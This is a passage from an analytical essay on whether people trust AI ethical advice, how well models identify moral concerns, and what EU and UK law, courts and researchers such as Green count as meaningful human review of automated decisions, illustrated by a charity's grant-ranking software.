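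For each of ten qualities, participants chose the better passage or said they had no preference. The score for each quality ran from −10, for someone who always chose the computer, to +10, for someone who always chose the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement, and −1 for fairness, virtue and trustworthiness. Someone with the median score for agreement therefore chose the computer's passage in two more pairs than the student's. The computer had no significant advantage in compassion.

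Almost everyone believes armed robbery is wrong, so in cases like this people were comparing two explanations of the same verdict. The ratings give little idea of whether GPT-4 would notice a wrong that nobody had pointed out.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared ethical advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study by the same group, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary people.

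Online raters might miss subtle flaws in an argument, so for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch also recruited 69 MBA students and 17 ethics experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. The study used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4 was given one of his answers as a style example. Participants compared Appiah's and GPT-4's answers without knowing who wrote them, and found GPT-4's more useful 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result is compatible with no preference.

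### Persuasive is not the same as correct

A rating records a reader's impression of advice. It would be good evidence that the advice is right if readers could reliably recognise the right answer, but they often disagree about the answers to contested questions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that the average opinion of online raters is more reliable than Appiah's considered judgement. People have also been swayed by ChatGPT's advice both for and against pushing a stranger off a bridge, although the two recommendations cannot both be right.

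Good writing may explain part of the AI's success. Terwiesch concedes that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with the students' 324.

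The ratings are still encouraging, because they suggest that models can explain a moral concern clearly enough for a reviewer to consider it. A checker also needs to find the concern, and most tests of models don't measure this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models could match human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested the difference this preparation makes. They took 12 scenarios from earlier research, asked six models and some members of the public to identify what mattered morally in each, and had 590 other people compare the answers. Four of the models did significantly better than the human respondents, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios, removed morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant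 details. This time three models did significantly worse than the humans and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% to 41%.

An aid file looks more like the second set of scenarios, since nobody has removed the irrelevant details. However, all six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also used the best of several human answers for each scenario, which made the comparison harder for the models. This evidence against AI checkers also comes from lay ratings. The raters saw no significant difference between professional philosophers and members of the public, so either the philosophers were no better at these cases or the raters couldn't tell.

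### The same verdict for different reasons

Instead of using ratings, an organisation could test whether a checker reaches the same verdicts as people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 short moral questions, and also compared the reasons that people and models gave. Three people from a pool of five labelled each question, for example by saying whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable, and the majority view became the human verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched that verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, so on verdicts alone these models did about as well as anyone could expect.

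For 300 of the questions, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. For lists that allowed several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues calculated the overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If a person chose harm and respect and a model chose harm and honesty, the overlap would be one in three, or 0.33. For lists that allowed only one reason, they counted how often the choices matched.

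| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind judgements of everyday acts (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse (same choice) | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Reason for judging a claim about fairness (same choice) | 73% | 76% | 65% |

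The last column also includes four smaller models. A person and a model gave different main reasons for judging an excuse in 46% of comparisons, only somewhat more than the 37% for two people. These figures include cases where the verdicts also differed, so they do not show exactly how often a person and a model agreed on the verdict but not the reason.

The models' reasons did differ from people's in a consistent direction. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" and models most often chose "morally wrong". Models also mentioned promises much less often than people did. In one question, somebody asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since a car thief owes the toll like anyone else, while every model called it morally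 wrong.

This could matter for the charity. Suppose its software drops a family that the charity has already promised a grant. The officer and the AI checker both reject the decision, the officer because the charity would be breaking its promise and the checker because the family would go hungry. If the family then finds some work and can manage without the grant, the officer still rejects the decision but the checker no longer does.

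A test might not reveal the problem. If 95 of 100 broken promises in the test cases also left someone in hardship, a checker that looked only for hardship would agree with the officer in 95 of them. If the charity then moved to a region where only 60 in 100 broken promises caused hardship, agreement would fall to 60, although neither the checker nor the officer had changed standards. The charity could look for this weakness by changing one fact at a time, such as removing the hardship but leaving the promise broken. That would be more informative than asking the checker for its reasons, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

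The annotators were few and shared a broadly Central European background, so their reasons are not a standard that every model should meet. The leading models agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts and overlapped more in their reasons than people did. A model used to check another may therefore miss the same things.

### Enforcing a rule or making one

People may object to an AI checker even if it works well. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people's reaction depends on the AI's job. In the last of five experiments, 302 US residents read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour but could make more money by relaxing its standards. About half read that the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to enforce them, while the rest read that it needed someone to decide what the rules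 should be.

Participants then used a slider to say whether an AI called Evalu8 or a person called Everett would produce more ethical results. On a scale from 0 (favouring the person) to 100 (favouring the AI), the average was 46.9 for enforcing the rules and 34.5 for making them. Participants clearly favoured the person for making the rules. They were more open to an AI enforcing them but did not prefer it to a person, and their answers varied so widely that 46.9 is not clearly different from an even split.

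Their reasons fit this pattern. Among people who considered enforcement, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, and 33% said that moral situations need a human. Among those who considered making the rules, the figures were 18% and 52%.

The first four experiments were more favourable to AI. Each participant read about either an AI or a human in charge of compliance, without comparing the two. In the first experiment, which had 259 participants, average willingness to buy a company's running shoes was 4.88 out of 7 if an AI was in charge and 4.53 if an executive was. The researchers found similar results for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students, and a larger difference for a bank among 299 adults recruited online. However, they had told participants that executives' pay depended on profits, which gave people a good reason to distrust a human checker.

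In the fourth experiment, with 601 people, some participants learned that the checker had previously put financial gains ahead of ethics. Their willingness to buy fell by about 1.4 points with an AI checker and 1.3 with a human one, while the AI's advantage over the human checker stayed at about 0.3. People evidently cared much more about whether the checker had a bad record than whether it was human.

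### Does acceptance make a checker legitimate?

Nyilasy and colleagues treat consumers' reactions as judgements about whether an AI's authority is legitimate. Acceptance matters in practice because people are less likely to cooperate with a checker they distrust, and their distrust may be justified. But these participants were shoppers. The researchers did not ask the factory workers whose conditions the checker would monitor, and those workers have a stronger claim to be heard.

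Whether people accept an AI's ethical advice can also depend heavily on what they know about it. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 642 people considered dilemmas from Appiah's column. One group, asked before seeing any advice, preferred an AI adviser to a human expert in 27.4% of cases. A second group read advice from both, labelled by source, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. This increase may partly reflect the change of question, from which adviser people wanted to which advice was more useful. A third group read the same advice without the labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

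Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar effect with older GPT-3.5 models. People agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whoever had actually written them. But in the most difficult dilemmas, they agreed more often with the AI's judgements than with the human ones.

An organisation could therefore make its AI checker more acceptable by hiding it, but this would make the checker's authority less legitimate because people can't challenge a checker they don't know about. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before revealing who wrote them, but acknowledge that this raises difficult questions about manipulation.

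Even if an informed public liked AI checkers, it would have to settle whose values they should apply. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would advise. A hospital that used it would have had to choose the ethicist, and patients could reasonably have asked why that person's views should govern their care. Modern models learn from far more people, but whoever trains or instructs them still has to decide what they should do when those people disagree. Poland's profiling system failed in court over a similar question of authority, and a survey showing that people liked the profiles would not have settled it.

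### Dividing the work

The charity could sensibly use an AI checker to compare every file with the rules its board has adopted. The checker could flag a family the charity had already promised a grant, a refusal based on an out-of-date income, or a case similar to one where the officer overrode the ranking. It could also suggest facts that the ranking ignores, such as a child's disability. To find out what the checker misses, the officer could read a random sample of files and write down her own concerns before seeing what the checker flagged.

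The checker should be able to add files to her queue but not remove those that other rules send there. A false alarm would take a few minutes of her time. If the checker missed a problem, the charity would be no worse off than without the checker, as long as nobody treats an unflagged file as approved.

Because AI recommendations can sway people so easily, the checker should raise questions in its notes without answering them. For example, the officer can investigate a note that "the charity promised this family a grant in March, and the new ranking drops it." If the checker adds that dropping the family is unfair, she may adopt that conclusion without investigating. The checker also needs a way to report that the rules do not settle a case, since models have seldom expressed indecision unprompted and AI graders often disagree about what a written specification requires.

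The board would still have to decide how much a promise should count against another family's greater need. The officer could apply that decision to cases the board had not foreseen, and pass the hardest ones back to the board. If the charity breaks its promise, somebody with the power to restore the grant should explain the decision to the family and listen to their objections.

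## What laws, courts and researchers count as real review

A charity that has its officer sign every refusal may hope that her signature will satisfy the law as well as the families. In the EU and the UK, people have special rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. An organisation can avoid some of these rules by giving a person a real part in the decision, so regulators and judges have had to work out how much a reviewer must do. Most of their answers concern the reviewer's power, knowledge and time, and few explain how to judge what is fair.

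### Decisions by software alone

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

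If one click by an employee were enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, any company could easily avoid the rule. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is still unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

The EU Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan. A lender had turned someone down after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, since it did not grant or refuse loans itself. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say the lender was responsible and the lender could say its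 employee was, while the applicant learned little about the score from either company.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the employee had real power to decide differently, provided the score was decisive. It can be hard to establish whether it was. Suppose a lender refuses 190 of 200 applicants with low scores and 10 of 200 with high scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file and usually reaching the same conclusion. An investigator could look at the low-scoring applicants who had steady incomes and few debts. If staff refused nearly all of them too, the score was probably decisive.

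Dutch courts had to decide whether employees had meaningfully reviewed software decisions in a dispute between Uber and several drivers. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and said that its staff had looked into the cases. A district court accepted this account in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the human part was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The appeal court's approach seems fairer, since a driver cannot see what happened inside the company, while Uber can keep records of it.

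Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to the same article of the GDPR. Fines that large give companies a strong reason to record what their reviewers do, but may also tempt them to produce records that look better than the reviews.

### Britain's test of "meaningful" involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with rules that have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them give their views and contest the result, and arranges human intervention if they ask for it. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. These generally require either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that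 calls for the decision.

These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which kinds of involvement count. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome.

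The UK's data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and have the authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and take account of the data behind the decision. She has to review the decision for every person, so spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system does not count either, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person.

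The regulator found that many employers fell short of this. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who used software to score job applicants and believed that it only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person makes the final click.

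So one hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the software marks 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. If the manager properly considers the green candidates and half of the amber ones, 200 people have had a meaningful review and 800 have not. The bank customers whose applications showed a red light were in much the same position as the 800, because staff had discretion mainly over the yellow cases.

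The employer can fix this by reviewing every candidate properly, or it can admit that it automates rejections and provide the safeguards. A rejected candidate could then ask for a human to reconsider the decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says this reviewer needs the original data, any new evidence from the candidate and the power to change the result. The employer should act on the request within a month in most cases. It should also monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

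The regulator's position could still change. It intends the draft to inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November, its successor, the Information Commission, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

### More human involvement, fewer rights

If the charity were British and its officer properly considered every family, household 501 would not have the safeguards that apply when software decides alone. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. This exclusion is reasonable if the officer catches the problems an appeal would have caught, but it is worse for the family if she works conscientiously and still defers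 to the ranking, as many people in experiments have done.

For public authorities, Huq finds another protection in a case from the 1970s. Tameside's newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

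Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. The courts would probably not demand much, because they leave the choice of inquiries mainly to the authority and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test can become more demanding without being changed, because the more an official relies on a system, the more information about that system matters.

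Lord Diplock's other requirement, that a decision-maker must ask the right question, may be even more useful for outputs that involve value judgements. Suppose a law requires a council to help the families in greatest need, but the council buys software that ranks families by how much they would gain. Even if the predictions were perfect, an official who followed them would be answering the wrong question. If the law required only that the council help families "fairly", however, the duty to inquire would not settle which ranking the official should choose.

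### A reviewer who knows about automation bias

The EU's AI Act also covers providers, the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, education and credit scoring. The overseer has to be able to stay aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

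Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 puts the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the wrong company, or on too few companies. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but it cannot control how tired the overseer is, how many cases she has or how her manager reacts when she disagrees. They argue that deployers should share the duty, and that providers should not be able to satisfy it with a notice. A notice may well do very little. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, a warning did not stop a biased system from influencing professionals.

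The Act also lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. The provider can do this if, for example, a person has already assessed the case and the system is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system whatever its makers intended. If the provider judges wrongly, a system that needs human oversight is exempt from Article 14.

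Proving automation bias afterwards would be hard too. One bad decision is weak evidence, since people also make mistakes without software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer knew about automation bias and how quickly she worked. A figure like Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim would persuade most experts. Even an organisation that met every requirement of the AI Act could still have made an automated decision under the GDPR, because in SCHUFA the court looked at how much the score mattered to the whole lending process.

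### Whose idea of fairness binds the reviewer?

We usually need some idea of what a reviewer should have decided before we can say that she relied too much on software. This is easy when the software gets an income wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show how hard it is when the question is fairness. A provider tells its customers that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but the employer might still think it is fair.

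The employer would have a good point, because no list of seven people could pass. The most even split is four and three, so even a list drawn by lottery would fail the test for one sex or the other. A reviewer who overrode the software to meet the provider's number would have to invite six or eight people instead, whether or not anyone had treated the women unfairly.

With more applicants, the comparison is more informative, but the tests can still give different results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software picks 40 men and 33 women. The women's selection rate is 82.5% of the men's, which passes the provider's test. But the rates differ by seven percentage points, and the employer's own policy allows no more than five. EU discrimination law sets no fixed number, so a court might decide either way.

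If the reviewer approves this list, she makes no mistake by the provider's standard but misses a clear breach of her employer's. She may also be approving unlawful discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's statistic does not bind her, since Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, and that she should consider discrimination law instead. That seems right. Her employer can presumably also hold her to a stricter policy, but not to one that breaks the law.

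However, this leaves her guessing how a court would see the case. Nobody can check even the court's answer against an independent standard. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the result of one legal procedure is to hold another.

The employer can measure the software's influence on the reviewer by hiding its picks from her in some cases. That takes no standard of fairness, but the employer needs one to say how much of the influence is bias. If the reviewer doesn't know which standard applies, it is hardly fair to blame her for missing a breach.

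### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the country's rules leave people harmed by AI without reliable redress. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

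Asking a reviewer for an objective view makes sense when she is checking whether someone committed fraud. But when she is deciding whether household A or household B should come first, she may be informed and independent and still have only her own values to go on.

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He said they can also make a flawed or controversial system look acceptable. For example, an agency that would struggle to defend using software to cut benefits can say that a person checks every case. If something goes wrong, the public may then blame that person instead of the officials who bought the software.

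Green wants the agency to justify using the system before it does so. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for this kind of decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The Joint Committee's proposals are partly similar. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee recommends requiring prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. The government missed its mid-November deadline for replying.

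Green's proposal suits many of the value judgements in this field, because designers often make them before any reviewer sees a case. People at a public hearing could have asked why the UK's liver score should count only five years of life, a question that a surgeon with one liver and one named patient could not raise. Someone might also have raised the constitutional objection to Poland's profiling system before it had sorted a large part of the country's unemployed people.

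The proposal also has weaknesses. Approval in advance cannot settle cases that nobody has imagined, which was Hart's point about toy cars in the park. A charity with 500 grants can't afford the kind of study a national benefits agency could run. And an agency can test whether its reviewers catch wrong incomes, but not whether they catch unfair rankings. For rankings, it could show only that reviewers judge independently and apply the agreed priorities consistently, and it would have to ask the public to accept that as enough.

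### Dividing the work, and answering for it

Green's criticism is strongest against policies that expect one person at the end of a process to catch everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several people. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. A system designer watches results across many patients and retrains the model if it gets worse. A compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining when patients' reports show a problem.

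This arrangement would help with problems that don't show up in a single file. The charity's officer cannot tell from household 501 alone that the software tends to pass over large families, but a colleague who looks at a whole year of grants can. Someone still has to decide whether the pattern is wrong. If the colleague cannot change the ranking rule and the officer may change only individual cases, the charity could keep passing over large families even with two attentive reviewers.

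Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that overseers can miss errors or add their own, and that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. But they think better design can often make oversight work. Allegheny County's call workers give this view some support, because they caught many scores that were too low. Green could reply that the county discovered this by accident, after the tool was in use.

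Defenders of human review can also say that Green focuses too much on errors. A reviewer may listen to a family, notice that a letter would be cruel, explain the refusal in plain words and accept responsibility for it, all of which is valuable even if she changes few decisions. Crick cites the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system should respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility. A reviewer with empathy but no authority would meet neither condition well, because the family's reasons could not affect the result and she would be answering for somebody else's choice.

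Green's demand for honesty still applies to this defence. A charity that employs an officer to listen and explain should not tell donors that she makes the ranking fair. Crick also points out that families need to know that AI influenced the decision and have an effective way to challenge it, because a sympathetic officer may be wrong.

### What each would accept as proof

| Who is judging the review | What would persuade them that it is real |
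|---|---|
| The ICO, in its draft guidance | Records of a trained person with authority considering every case before the decision takes effect |
| The EU Court of Justice, in SCHUFA | Signs that the lender did not draw strongly on the automated score |
| The Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Proof from the company that its staff's part was more than symbolic |
| Huq | Reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable |
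| Laux and Ruschemeier | Expert evidence about the reviewer's working conditions, and measures against automation bias that work |
| Green | Evidence that oversight works, and public approval, before the system is in use |
| Gaube and colleagues | Less frequent and less severe harm |
| Defenders of accountability and empathy | A family that someone has listened to, and a person with real power who answers for the result |

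An organisation could satisfy some of these standards and not others. Suppose the charity's officer spends ten minutes on each file, understands the software, can change any ranking and writes down her reasons, but departs from the recommended order in only one case in a hundred. Her records would probably satisfy the ICO. A judge who followed SCHUFA might still ask whether the ranking was decisive, although that case concerned a score from an outside company and the charity runs its own software. Green would ask what evidence the charity had beforehand that an officer in her position would notice an unfair ranking.

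Gaube and colleagues would ask whether she had reduced harm. The charity could count the families who went hungry because of a wrong income figure, but it could not count the harm from her choice between A and B until it had decided which should come first.
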